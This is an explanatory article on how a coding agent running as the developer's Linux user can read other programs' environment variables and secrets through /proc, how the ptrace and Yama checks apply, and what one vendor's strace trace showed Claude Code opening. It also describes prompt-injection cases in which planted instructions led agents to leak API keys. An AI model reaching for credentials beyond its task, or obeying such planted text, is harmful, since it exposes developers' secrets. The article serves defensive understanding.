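# What a coding agent can learn from a developer's other running programs

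## Why a coding agent has the same access as the person who starts it

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it read files, run commands and use the network to do programming work. Examples include Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Developers often run these agents on their own laptops, in a terminal or editor, alongside a browser, a chat client and other programs. By default, the agent runs under the developer's user account, and the operating system grants most access based on the account. The agent can therefore reach a lot of data unrelated to the code it is working on, including some of the passwords, keys and login tokens that other programs hold.

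### The model, the harness and the child processes

The language model by itself has no access to the laptop. It takes in text and returns text, usually on a server that its provider runs. OpenAI says the model "can only propose shell commands". The program around the model, called the harness, runs those commands.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI. The harness sends the provider a prompt that contains standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the current directory and shell, and the developer's request. The model returns either a message for the developer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the project's README. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it on the laptop, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model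 produces a message and the turn ends.

A harness also acts without being asked by the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists text that Claude Code adds to the conversation this way, such as the project's instruction files and a note when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk.

When the harness runs git or a test suite, the operating system starts a new process, or running program, as the harness's child. That child often starts more processes. For example, a package manager runs install scripts, and a test runner loads the project's own code. The model receives only what these programs print. Anyone reading a log of file accesses therefore has to work out whether "the agent opened this file" means that the model asked for the file, that the harness reads it at every start, or that a script three levels below the harness opened it for some unrelated purpose.

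### User IDs separate people

Linux attaches a number, the user ID, to every process. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a process carries several such IDs, which normally have the same value; they determine who owns the process and which files and shared resources it may use. A child process gets copies of its parent's IDs. If the developer's account has the number 1000, the shell runs as 1000, the harness that the developer starts from the shell runs as 1000, and so do git, the compiler and the test runner. (There are special programs that run under the identity of the file's owner instead, but ordinary development tools are not among them.)

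This scheme comes from machines that many people shared. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1978, revised from their 1974 article) describes a system in which each user has a number, each file carries its owner's number, and nine bits specify whether the owner, the owner's group and everyone else may read, write or execute the file. Doug McIlroy, a Bell Labs researcher in the early days of Unix, recalled on the TUHS Unix history mailing list (2019) that time-sharing at first aimed to give each user a virtual computer, and that separate permissions for owners and others arose when it became clear that people also wanted to share.

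Ritchie (1977) explains in *On the Security of UNIX* that the system compares a process's user ID with the file's and applies the owner's permissions if they match. To keep files private, he advised making them "inaccessible to others", meaning other people with accounts on the same machine. He thought this was necessary and largely sufficient.

That advice assumes a threat model, meaning a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what they assume to be safe. Here the threat model is roughly that a person's files need protection from other users, and that the programs the person runs work for them. But a developer's laptop usually has no other users, and nearly all of its many programs, from many vendors, run as the same user. The kernel still makes its comparison at every file access, and nearly always finds a match.

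*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) offers an explanation for why operating systems didn't give every program its own identity. A permission list has to name the parties it admits, and somebody has to keep the names current. Processes start and stop all the time, while the set of people with accounts rarely changes, so systems built on such lists settled on accounts. Administrators sometimes create a separate account for one program, and Android goes further by keeping each app out of parts of the file system that other apps own. Desktop Linux mostly does neither for the programs a person starts by hand.

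*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) states that an agent on a personal laptop has the same access permissions as its user. Anthropic advertises the same access to its customers: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Anthropic also says that Claude Code needs the developer's permission for files outside the project directory. The harness makes that request, and ordinary file permissions are not involved. A blog post, *Your coding agent has your keys*, points out that file permissions cannot distinguish a command the developer typed from one the agent ran.

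Ordinary file permissions do not keep two of the developer's programs apart, because both run under the same user ID. The kernel still makes a further check before letting one process read another's memory or starting environment, and a sandbox (operating-system limits on which files, processes and network hosts a program can reach) can greatly restrict access.

### An example laptop

Take a Linux laptop with one developer and one account, number 1000. The following are running:

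- **A browser, signed in to a cloud provider's console.** The developer typed a password and a one-time code this morning, and since then the browser has proved the login with a cookie. The password is a secret, a value that lets whoever holds it do something that other people cannot. The cookie is a session secret: it proves that a user has already logged in, so someone who copied it could use the console without the password or the code.
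- **An editor, started from a shell that had exported an API token.** Exporting puts the token into the shell's environment, the list of NAME=value strings that a program receives when it starts, usually copied from the program that started it. The editor received a copy of the token this way, whether or not it has any use for one, and closing the shell does not take the copy back.
- **A chat client, logged in to the company's workspace.** It holds a session secret of its own.
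- **An unlocked keyring.** A keyring is the desktop service that stores passwords and keys and hands them to programs while it is unlocked. On this laptop it unlocks when the developer logs in, so the mail program can fetch its password without a prompt.
- **A coding agent in a second terminal.** The developer opened this terminal later, and its shell never exported the token.

The environments on this laptop also contain service addresses, which are non-secret values that give the location of a service that holds or uses secrets. One example is the path of the socket where ssh-agent, a small program that keeps SSH keys in memory, takes requests to sign something. Reading the path doesn't reveal a key, but a program that can connect to the socket may be able to have ssh-agent use one. A list of "sensitive variables" should therefore separate addresses from secrets.

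*Your coding agent has your keys* describes a simpler arrangement, in which a developer exports a token and then starts the agent from the same terminal, so the agent and every tool it runs inherit the token. On the example laptop, the agent was started from a second terminal and did not inherit the token. It would have to get the token from another process, such as the editor, which is a same-user process (a running program with the same user ID as the agent).

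### Opening, context entry and loss

A headline reading "AI agent accessed developer's API token" could describe any of three events, some much more worrying than others.

1. **Opening.** The agent's software reads the data. The token is now in the memory of one more program on the laptop, which may do nothing with it.
2. **Context entry.** The data becomes part of the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next answer. With a hosted model, this means that the data has gone to the model provider.
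3. **Loss.** The data reaches someone who should not have it.

Programs that a coding agent runs often open files without the contents entering the model's context. For example, a test suite reads a database password from a configuration file, connects to the database, and prints that 42 tests passed. The harness sends the model only the printed line, so the password never enters the prompt.

A secret is hard to remove once it enters an agent's context. Bolin explains that Codex sends the conversation so far with every request, so a secret that appears once in a command's output goes to the provider again with each later request, at least until the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Claude Code also writes every message and tool result to a plaintext file in the developer's home directory. This leaves a new copy of the secret on disk, owned by the same user ID as the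 developer's other files.

Whether context entry counts as a loss depends on the threat model. Vyskočil and colleagues list the vendor's ability to read all prompts and files as a risk, but they call it unavoidable with commercial services and leave the vendor's trustworthiness outside the scope of their defense. That seems reasonable for a container system, which can do little about it. But a company that has agreed to send a provider its source code, and not its customers' credentials, would count it as a loss if those credentials entered the context. If the model runs on the developer's own hardware, context entry sends nothing to an outside company.

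A coding agent can expose a developer's files without the model ever reading them. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* reports a test in which researchers had Cursor review a pull request, and Cursor installed a malicious package that the pull request had added. The package's code then ran on the developer's machine with the developer's access. Such code can read a file and send it elsewhere, and someone who monitors only the prompts would not see it happen.

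In other cases, all three events happen in order. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyzes a past attack in which instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read API keys from a project's configuration and send them to an attacker's server, using a command that the harness allowed without asking the developer. The hidden instructions are an example of prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that the model treats as an instruction. Another example would be a repository comment containing an instruction for any agent that reads it to include the local shell settings in its answer.

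### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The operating system let the agent open the file because nothing about the request was irregular. Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and they give Unix file permissions as an example. To open a file, a program supplies the file's name, without a key or a stated purpose, and the kernel checks the user ID to decide whether to allow it. The agent on the example laptop has the developer's authority simply because the developer started it.

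Every program the developer runs, including editor extensions and package install scripts, holds the same ambient authority, and people have worried about Trojan horses for as long as there have been shared computers. An agent differs in who decides how that authority is used. Whoever writes an ordinary program fixes what it does in advance, and a developer can at least ask whether that person is trustworthy. An agent chooses its next command partly on the basis of text it has just read, and NVIDIA's researchers note that the same query will likely take a different course each time. A developer who trusts Anthropic or OpenAI therefore still has to decide whether to trust the README the agent reads.

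Hardy (1988) gives the classic account of a program that misuses its authority for someone else in *The Confused Deputy*, a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there, so that it could record statistics on its own use. The same directory held the billing file. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

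No part of the system had malfunctioned. The compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the license, and it had "no way to keep them apart". Hardy points out that making the compiler reject the billing file's name would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and rejecting the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy instead proposed capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would not have had one for that file.

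*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the story to coding harnesses. In its version, the deputy's two masters are the person who installed the agent and whatever remote file or tool description the agent last retrieved. The fit is loose, because the agent gets instructions from both sides but authority only from the developer. The accident still works the same way, though. At Tymshare, the user supplied a file name and the compiler supplied the permission. Similarly, someone who writes a hostile README needs no account on the laptop, because the agent already has the developer's permissions.

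Tymshare's repair is hard to apply to a coding agent. The agent would have to act with full authority for the developer and none for a web page, but it can't reliably tell whose instruction it is carrying out, whereas the compiler could tell which file name had come from the user. Harnesses try to mark the source of each instruction. Codex, for example, labels each item in the prompt with a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with system text at the top. But the model processes everything as one stream of tokens, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past attempts to separate instructions from data.

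## How one program can read another's environment variables

On the example laptop, the editor started with the developer's API token in its environment. The coding agent has no copy of the token, but both programs run as user 1000. Linux provides each program's starting environment as a file, and it normally lets programs run by the same user read these files for one another. The agent can therefore usually read the token from the editor's file, although a stricter rule usually prevents the agent from reading the rest of the editor's memory.

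### From the shell to the child

The developer's `export` command put the token in the first shell's environment, alongside entries such as HOME (the path of the developer's home directory) and PATH (the list of directories where the shell looks for programs). The environment format described in the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* allows any string as a value and has no way to mark one as secret.

Starting the editor from this shell takes two system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel. The shell first calls fork, which creates a child process with a copy of the shell's environment. The child, still running the shell's code, then calls execve, which replaces that code with the editor's but keeps the same process number.

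A program that calls execve supplies the new program's path, its command-line arguments and a list of environment strings. As the Linux man-pages' *execve* describes, the kernel overwrites the old program's memory, and the strings on the list become the new program's environment. A shell normally lists every variable the developer has exported, but the kernel doesn't require that. One example program in the manual supplies an empty list, so the program it starts has no environment variables. A launcher could likewise give the editor HOME and PATH but not the token. In Bourne-style shells, a developer can also write NAME=value before a command to give the variable to that command and nothing else started from the shell.

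Environment variables are large enough to hold most secrets. On a machine with 4 kB memory pages, one environment string can be up to 128 kB long, which is enough for an entire private key.

The editor has its own copy of the token, so it keeps the old value until it exits, even if the developer deletes the variable from the shell or exports a new one. It usually passes copies to the processes it starts, such as extensions, language servers and the shells in its built-in terminal. A developer who starts the agent in that terminal gives it the token directly. To withdraw the token, the developer would have to find and stop all these processes, so it is easier to revoke it at the service that issued it.

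Whether the agent gets the token also depends on where the developer puts the export command. A shell fills its environment partly from system-wide files and partly from the user's own startup scripts. If the developer had put the export in a startup script that every terminal reads, the second terminal and the agent would both have had the token.

The manual has long warned about environment variables, in a passage that begins "Clearly there is a security risk here." It warns that someone could set unusual values to make a command misbehave. It does not cover secrets that other programs might read.

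### What /proc/PID/environ contains

Linux presents every running process as a numbered directory under /proc. The files in it aren't stored on the disk, and the kernel produces their contents when a program reads them. The file `environ` contains the environment that the process received when its current program started, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026). If the program adds, changes or removes variables afterwards, the file normally does not reflect this. (A program can change which part of its memory the file refers to, but ordinary programs have little reason to.)

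Some programs read a token from an environment variable when they start, then delete the variable so that their child processes don't inherit it. The token normally remains in the parent's `environ` file for as long as the parent runs, however, because that file shows the environment as it was at startup.

The files in a process's directory normally belong to the user and group that the process runs as, as the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid(5)* explains, and only the owner may read `environ`. That does not stop the agent, which runs as the same user as the editor. (The security vendor grith, whose recordings the next section covers, counted 256 opened environments.)

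File ownership is not enough, though. Red Hat's *Permission denied when reading /proc/$PID/* owned by the user* describes a user who owned a process and its `environ` file and had read permission, but still got an error because the kernel applied a second test.

### The ptrace access check

That second test is the ptrace access check. Debuggers use the ptrace system call to stop another program, look through its memory and change it. The kernel checks whether one process may do this to another, and it applies the same check to many other kinds of inspection, including reading `environ`.

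The Linux manual page *ptrace(2)* lists the steps of the check in order. Here the caller is the process that opens the file, and the target is the process whose environment the file contains.

1. **Same thread group.** If the caller and the target are threads of one process, the kernel allows access immediately.
2. **User and group IDs.** The target's real, effective and saved user IDs must all match the caller's user ID, and its three group IDs must all match the caller's group ID. A caller with a privilege named CAP_SYS_PTRACE passes without a match.
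3. **Dumpable state.** The target has an attribute named "dumpable", which is normally 1. If it has any other value, the kernel refuses access, again unless the caller has CAP_SYS_PTRACE.
4. **Security modules.** Linux can load modules that add their own rules, such as SELinux, Smack and Yama, and any of them may refuse. A built-in module, commoncap, always runs.

If no step leads to a refusal, the kernel allows access. (The manual numbers the steps differently, because it gives a separate step to choosing which of the caller's IDs to compare. For `environ` these are the filesystem IDs, which almost always equal the effective ones.)

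Linux divides the power of the administrator, root, into privileges called capabilities, and CAP_SYS_PTRACE is one of them. These have little to do with the capabilities that Hardy proposed. A coding agent that a developer starts from an ordinary terminal has none of these privileges, so it has to pass the check on its IDs.

All this assumes that the agent can see the editor's /proc directory, which a PID namespace or the hidepid mount option can hide.

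**The thread-group rule** lets a thread pass the access check for any thread in its own process. Colomar (2020), in *ptrace.2*, passed on a bug report claiming that the rule was wrong because a thread can never attach to another thread of its own process. The kernel developer Jann Horn replied with code showing that the access check does succeed in this case and that attaching fails for an unrelated reason. A comment in the code explains that security modules should not be able to stop a process from inspecting itself. On the laptop, the harness therefore always passes the check for its own environment. Git and the test runner are separate processes, so the remaining steps apply to them.

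**The ID rule** compares groups as well as users. In Red Hat's example, the user's group ID is 501, but the `environ` file belongs to the group root. A process running under a different group from its user would produce this listing, and the mismatch would explain the refusal. The programs on the example laptop all started from one login and have the same user and group, so they pass this check.

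**The dumpable rule** uses an attribute that originally determined whether the kernel may write a crashed program's memory to a file, known as a core dump. Torvalds (2026), in *ptrace*, remarks that dumpability is fundamentally about a task's memory image and calls its broader use in the access check an "odd special case". The broader use does make some sense, since memory that shouldn't be written to disk probably shouldn't be read by other programs either.

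A process can make itself non-dumpable. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026), it also normally becomes non-dumpable when it changes its effective user or group, or when it starts a program that runs as the file's owner or whose file grants it extra capabilities. Most desktop programs do none of these things. When a process is non-dumpable, root owns the files in its /proc directory, and the agent would fail both the ordinary file permission check and the ptrace access check.

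The protection doesn't pass from parent to child. An ordinary execve sets the attribute back to 1, so each program has to request the protection after it starts. Suppose a non-dumpable password manager starts a helper with a token in the helper's environment. The agent can't read the password manager's `environ` file, but it can read the helper's unless the helper has also requested the protection.

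According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Linux Kernel Flaw Leaks SSH Keys and Password Hashes*, a serious flaw in this part of the kernel, present since November 2016, could let unprivileged local users read SSH private keys and the system's password hashes. The article recommends that administrators install the available kernel updates.

The security modules differ in what they restrict. The built-in commoncap module requires the caller to have all the capabilities that the target has and to be in the same user namespace (a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own set of user IDs and privileges). A caller with CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's namespace is exempt from both requirements. If an agent and an editor both run without special privileges in the same namespace, the agent passes this check. SELinux or Smack could still deny access, depending on the policy that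 the distribution or administrator has loaded.

A paragraph in the kernel's own documentation appears to contradict this account because it omits a case that *ptrace(2)* lists explicitly, in which the two processes have matching IDs. According to the paragraph, which Nakryiko (2025) added in *docs,procfs*, a process needs either CAP_SYS_PTRACE with READ access or CAP_PERFMON, a capability for performance monitoring, to read another's `environ`. Taken literally, this would stop the agent from reading the editor's environment. The kernel's documentation for Yama, however, starts from the fact that users can inspect their own processes. The fuller account in *ptrace(2)* is the one to follow here. Nakryiko's paragraph is still useful for the detail that CAP_PERFMON gives a profiling tool access to other programs' environments but not to `/proc/PID/mem`.

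### Why Yama protects memory and leaves the environment readable

Since Linux 2.6.27, the kernel has had two modes of ptrace access check instead of one. READ covers operations that the Linux man-pages describe as "less dangerous", including reading `environ`. ATTACH covers more dangerous operations, such as attaching a debugger or writing to another process's memory. Reading the whole of another program's memory through `/proc/PID/mem` also requires ATTACH, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mem(5)*.

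The environment is part of the process's memory, so the same token can fall under either mode, depending on how a program tries to reach it. According to Nakryiko, `mem` is treated more strictly because programs can write through it as well as read. `environ` only allows reading, which makes it less dangerous to the target, since nobody can make the editor misbehave by reading its environment. But someone who reads a production password through `environ` gets the same password as someone who finds it in memory.

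The check described above applies to both modes, and commoncap treats them alike, but Yama does not. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* explains that the module addresses a weakness in Linux, namely that a user is "able to examine the memory and running state of any of their processes". In its example, an attacker who has taken over the chat client Pidgin could attach to the same person's Firefox, SSH sessions or GPG agent and extract credentials that give access to more systems. A coding agent that follows a hostile instruction is in much the same position as the compromised Pidgin.

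An administrator controls Yama through a setting named ptrace_scope, which has four values:

| ptrace_scope | Who may attach to a process | Effect on reading `environ` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Any process that passes the other steps | None |
| 1 (Yama's default) | Normally only an ancestor of the process, such as the program that started it | None |
| 2 | Only processes with CAP_SYS_PTRACE | None |
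| 3 | No process, and nobody can change the setting back while the system is running | None |

The last column is the same throughout because Yama restricts only operations that need ATTACH, plus the ptrace request a child makes to have its parent trace it. Setting ptrace_scope to 3 would protect the editor's memory, but the agent could still read the editor's token from `environ`. An administrator who has read that ptrace_scope stops programs from stealing each other's credentials might reasonably think this setting makes the token safe.

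According to the documentation, people who aren't developers or administrators rarely use ptrace, so system builders can restrict ATTACH for them with little disruption. Restricting READ would probably disrupt more users, because ordinary monitoring tools depend on reading information about the user's own processes. In the Red Hat article, for example, the user who could not read `environ` also could not run numastat, which reports how a process uses memory.

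Yama's protection has a few exceptions, even for memory. At setting 1, a program can attach to processes it started, so the harness may inspect the memory of a test runner or development server that it launched. A program can also name another process that may attach to it, which KDE, Chromium and Firefox do for their crash handlers. The Linux man-pages warn that a program that sandboxes itself in a new user namespace inadvertently weakens Yama's protection at settings 1 and 2. None of these exceptions gives an agent general access to the browser or editor at setting 1.

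### Four tokens on the example laptop

Under these rules, whether the agent can read a token depends on how the token got into the program. The table applies to a laptop that has Yama with ptrace_scope set to 1, where the agent runs without special privileges or a sandbox and no other security module interferes.

| How the program got the token | Can the agent read it in `environ`? | Can the agent read it in memory? |
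| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer exported it and then started the editor | Yes, in the editor's | No |
| The developer exported it in another terminal after starting the editor | Only in those of programs started from that terminal afterwards | No, unless the agent started the program |
| A library loaded it from a .env file after the program started | Not in that program's, but possibly in its children's | Only if the agent started the program |
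| A non-dumpable process has it | No | No |

If a developer exports a token before starting the editor, the agent can read it from the file that holds the editor's environment variables. The kernel allows this because the two processes have the same user and group IDs, the editor is dumpable (assuming it hasn't requested otherwise), and the editor has no capabilities that the agent lacks. The kernel would refuse the agent access to the editor's memory, because the agent did not start the editor.

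The token does not appear in the `environ` file of the shell where the developer typed the export command, because that shell was already running when it acquired the token. Someone who checks that file to find out whether the token is exposed could wrongly conclude that it isn't, even though the editor's file contains it in plain text.

**Exported afterwards in another terminal.** Suppose the developer starts the editor, then opens a third terminal and exports a different token there. The editor never receives that token, and the third shell's `environ` file doesn't show it either, for the reason just given. At this point the agent cannot get the token from any `environ` file, and Yama prevents it from reading the shell's memory.

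Once the developer uses the terminal, every program started from it gets a copy of the token, including programs that have no use for it. A command that lists a directory finishes in a fraction of a second, and the file containing its environment variables disappears with it. A development server's copy stays readable until the server stops, which could be days later. A second agent session opened in that terminal would also inherit the token, so that agent wouldn't need to read another program's file to get it.

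Many projects keep passwords and keys in a text file named .env, with one NAME=value pair per line. A library reads the file when the application starts and adds the pairs to the application's environment. By then the kernel has already set up the starting environment, so the application's `environ` file does not contain them.

An application that reads secrets from a .env file after it starts can still expose them. If it starts worker processes and passes on its environment, the workers have the secrets in their starting environments. Some launchers read the .env file before starting the application, and the application's own `environ` file then contains all the secrets. An administrator therefore has to know which program reads the .env file, and when.

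Reading the .env file is simpler for the agent, since the file is usually in the project directory where it is working. The file belongs to user 1000, so ordinary file permissions let the agent open it whether or not the application is running. A team that moves its secrets from exported variables to a .env file removes them from one program's `environ` file but puts them among the files the agent is most likely to look at.

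The Linux kernel documentation names ssh-agent as a program that makes itself non-dumpable. The coding agent and ssh-agent both run as user 1000, so their user and group IDs match, but the kernel's ptrace access check fails at the next step because ssh-agent is non-dumpable. The check fails in both READ and ATTACH mode and at every ptrace_scope setting, so the coding agent can't read ssh-agent's starting environment or the keys in its memory.

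The protection only prevents inspection, so a program that can connect to ssh-agent's socket may still be able to use the keys. Many other programs on the laptop have the socket's path in their environments, and most of them are dumpable.

The documentation says that some applications protect themselves by making their processes non-dumpable, "but many do not". Whoever wrote the program decides whether to do this, and a developer can't assume that any given desktop program does. This is presumably why Yama's developers wanted a rule that covers every program, though their rule doesn't restrict access to environment variables.

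### macOS and Windows

macOS has no /proc directory, but its kernel can still supply a process's arguments and starting environment to another program of the same user. It withholds the environment for some programs, notably Apple's own system programs while System Integrity Protection is on. (This is the feature that stops even an administrator from modifying protected parts of the system.) An editor or language runtime that the developer installed may fall outside this protection, and a token in its starting environment is then about as exposed as on Linux. For memory, the rules are tighter. An app built with Apple's hardened runtime generally refuses access to its memory unless its developer signed it with a permission for debugging. Apple has changed these rules over the years, so anyone who defends a group of Macs should test the releases they actually use.

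On Windows, a child process also gets a copy of its parent's environment by default, though the parent can supply a different one. Windows keeps the environment in the process's own memory and has no equivalent of the `environ` file. Another program generally needs the right to read the process's memory to see its environment, as there is no weaker access mode for the environment alone. The user who started a process has this right by default, so an agent running as the developer can usually read the editor's environment and also the rest of its memory, which Yama would stop it from reading on the example laptop. Windows blocks the agent if the editor runs at a higher integrity level, for instance because the developer started the editor as an administrator and the agent normally. It also blocks access to the memory of protected processes, which include some antivirus services but not ordinary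 editors or browsers.

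## What system-call traces of coding agents recorded

The access rules let a coding agent read the environments of most programs its developer runs. Nearly all the published measurements of whether agents do this come from one company, grith, which sells a program for supervising coding agents. Its *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/*/environ Reads. 256 Succeeded. Codex* reports a test from March 2026 in which Claude Code opened the environment files of 256 running processes, including a browser, a chat client and a keyring, while it made a small change to a web service. Codex CLI did the same job and opened none. The counts are probably sound, but the company's explanation for them is not, and nobody outside Anthropic seems to know the real reason.

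### The task and the recording

The test project was a small Node.js service for managing user accounts. The route that creates a user accepted any input, and grith asked each agent to add checks on the name, email address and password and to return an error when a check failed. The change takes about 20 lines in one file. Both agents completed the task correctly.

The company grith ran the agents under strace, a Linux tool that logs the system calls a program makes. It set strace to follow every process the agents started, so the log covers git, npm and any shells as well as the harness. To keep the log manageable, grith recorded only the calls that open files, list directories, start programs or make network connections. The tests used Claude Code 2.1.72 and Codex CLI 0.113.0 on Ubuntu 24.04. A second Claude Code run gave almost the same results.

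Both agents had more freedom than a cautious developer would give them. grith turned off Claude Code's permission prompts and ran Codex in "full-auto" mode, which executes most commands without asking but keeps them in a sandbox. These settings probably had little effect on whether the environment files were opened. If Claude Code opens them at startup, as the company says, the harness does so without a request from the model, and permission prompts cover only what the model requests.

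| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 17.9 s | 42.2 s |
| Different files opened for reading | 2,779 | 303 |
| Files written | 10 | 20 |
| Directory scans | 368 | 750 |
| Different subprocesses started | 14 | 25 |
| Environment files tried | 752 | 0 |
| Environment files opened | 256 | 0 |

According to grith, most of the 2,779 files were Claude Code's own plugins, settings and code modules. The process scan may account for more of them than that suggests. Besides the environment files, Claude Code opened three files per process, which give the process's name, state and full command line. That is 2,256 files for 752 processes. With the 256 environment files, the total is 2,512, slightly more than the difference between the two agents' file counts. Grith doesn't say whether its count includes files under /proc.

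### The 256 environments

Claude Code tried the environment file of every process visible in /proc, starting from process number 1. The kernel refused 496 of the 752 attempts, mostly for kernel processes and programs belonging to root. In the second run, Claude Code tried 756 files and opened 254. grith identifies these processes among the 256:

| Program | Processes |
| --- | --- |
| Firefox | 56 |
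| bash and tmux (terminal sessions) | 27 |
| VS Code | 15 |
| Zoom | 13 |
| Other Claude Code sessions | 7 |
| Slack | 6 |
| Other Codex sessions | 4 |
| Node.js programs | 4 |
| gnome-keyring-daemon | 3 |
| DBeaver (a database client) | 1 |

These rows add up to 136, which leaves 120 processes that the company doesn't identify.

grith describes the 256 as every process running under the current user. That may be slightly too broad, since the kernel would have refused access to any non-dumpable ones, such as ssh-agent. The three keyring processes evidently had no such protection on this machine.

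The number of files overstates how much separate information they contain. Firefox runs many processes, and each normally starts with nearly the same environment, so the 56 Firefox files may hold little more information than one. The total also depends on how many programs the user has open. This machine had eleven other agent sessions running, which suggests it was busier than most. Reading even one file could still expose a production password.

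### What an open shows

The article's headline refers to reads, but the log contains only opens. The difference is small because a program that opens a file nearly always reads it. The kernel also checks access when a program opens `environ`, so any program that opened it successfully could have read its contents.

A larger gap is that the trace shows the files were opened, but not whether their contents entered the model's context or leaked. grith did not log the contents, and it does not report which variables the files held or whether any of them was a secret. If Claude Code had put a token from Slack's environment into the prompt, the token would have travelled to Anthropic over the same encrypted connection as the rest of the prompt, and the log would have looked the same. The company writes that Claude Code "is not stealing your secrets". Nothing in the trace suggests otherwise, but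 the trace couldn't rule out theft.

A better test would be to put a fake token in another program's environment, run the agent, and search the session transcript and outgoing prompts for the token. That would at least show whether the token had entered the agent's context, whichever process had opened the file containing it.

All the figures come from one machine with one person's programs and settings. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, and it uses the article to invite readers to join the waiting list for a product that would detect or block such accesses. But grith published the strace options, test project and analysis scripts, so anyone with a Linux machine can repeat the test.

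No independent repeat seems to have appeared. *Watching what AI coding agents actually do*, posted by Dan in August, has the same title and numbers as the March article, so it adds no new measurement. The closest thing to a second trace is in vmitro's *I profiled Claude Code so you don't have to*, which investigated why Claude Code used so much memory. The log included reads and writes as well as opens. It showed Claude Code opening the file with its own login credentials 339 times in 181 seconds, and the published results mention no environment files of other programs. But vmitro attached strace to a session that was already running, which would have missed a scan at startup, so the trace is weak evidence for or against the March result.

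### Why the scan happens

grith explains the scan as a way for Claude Code to get the variables of the shell that started it. It says that a program launched from a terminal "cannot read them any other way on Linux".

Claude Code receives the shell's exported variables through execve when it starts. Anthropic's *Environment variables* also describes values that Claude Code inherits from the shell.

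The scan would also be a bad way to get these variables. The company gives the example of API keys exported in .zshrc, but the shell runs that script after it starts, so the shell's `environ` file normally doesn't contain them. To read its parent's variables, a program would need to open only one file. Opening hundreds more would also give it the PATH values of unrelated programs such as Firefox and Slack, which it would have no reason to use instead of the one it already had.

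An ordinary process listing fits the pattern better. The standard Linux command, `ps`, collects its information from /proc. In a 2002 message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Schultz complained that `ps` opened five files for each process (`stat`, `statm`, `status`, `cmdline` and `environ`), apparently whatever it was going to print. It did this for every process on the system, even if the user had asked about only one. Schultz added that opening `environ` would fail for most processes unless root ran the command. In the March trace, grith recorded attempts to open four of these five files for processes from number 1 upward, and access was refused for about two thirds of the `environ` files.

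Part of the old `ps` design has lasted, although a message from 2002 can't show how `ps` behaves on Ubuntu 24.04. Red Hat's *Why does the ps command iterate through all /proc/&lt;PID&gt;/ files* describes `ps` going through every process directory to answer a question about one process, in versions 5 to 7 of Red Hat's operating system. A reply in Red Hat's *ps -p uses huge amount of syscalls and system time* calls this a long-standing feature that results from how `ps` selects processes.

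The evidence on the environment files is weaker. Debian's *readproc.c*, part of the library that `ps` uses, contains a routine that opens and reads `environ`. But a plain `ps` command doesn't use many of the library's functions, and the routine's presence doesn't show when `ps` calls it. The Debian file is also from version 4.0.2, whereas a changelog from Ubuntu (2025) lists version 4.0.4 for the release that the March test used.

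If Claude Code ran `ps` or a similar tool at startup, strace would have followed that child process and logged its file opens, and Claude Code's count would have included them. A harness might list processes for ordinary reasons, such as finding a running editor to connect to, though this is a guess. grith doesn't mention `ps` as a child process, but it names few of Claude Code's 14 child processes.

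Whether `ps` or the harness itself opened the `environ` files matters to a defender because it affects where the 256 environments went. If `ps` opened them without being asked to print environments, it wouldn't normally include them in its output, so the harness would have received a list of processes without the tokens. If the harness opened them, the tokens were at least briefly in the memory of a program that sends text to a model provider. The answer also affects monitoring, because if a plain `ps` opens these files, developers have been causing the same accesses by hand for years, and an alarm on every `environ` open would go off constantly.

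The cause of the scan is unknown, but the raw log of the March test should show which program opened the environments. When strace follows several processes and writes to one file, it puts the process number on every line. This log also recorded each program start, so someone with access to it could identify the program in a few minutes. The published article doesn't include that breakdown. Outsiders can't easily check the source code either, since Claude Code is closed-source and compiled, as Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code -- Sandbox Analysis Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic does not appear to have commented on the scan.

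### Other files and connections in the March trace

Several of the other accesses came from the routine behavior of child processes. Both agents' sessions opened .npmrc, a settings file that can hold a login token for the npm package registry, although the task involved no publishing. grith attributes this to a single run of npm, which reads the file whenever it starts. Git and other child processes opened the developer's git settings 49 times in the Claude Code session and 47 times in the Codex session. Only the Claude Code session opened the SSH settings (twice) and the list of known SSH hosts (four times), which grith attributes to git working with remote repositories.

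Git also looked above the project directory. The test project was inside a larger repository, and Claude Code's session opened that repository's configuration file. Such files contain the addresses of remote repositories, and developers sometimes leave a password or token in them. Starting an agent in a subdirectory therefore doesn't limit it to that subdirectory's settings.

Codex picked up the developer's settings by starting a login shell before running a command, so the command would inherit any token that the profile scripts exported. Codex's zero in the environment row means that it didn't look in other programs' environment files, but the environments of its own commands may still have contained many secrets.

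Claude Code also wrote log files for Gmail and Google Calendar. The machine's owner had connected both to Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools and services. grith concludes that Claude Code initializes every configured MCP connection at startup, whatever the task. The log files are decent evidence that it initialized these two, but grith doesn't claim it read any mail.

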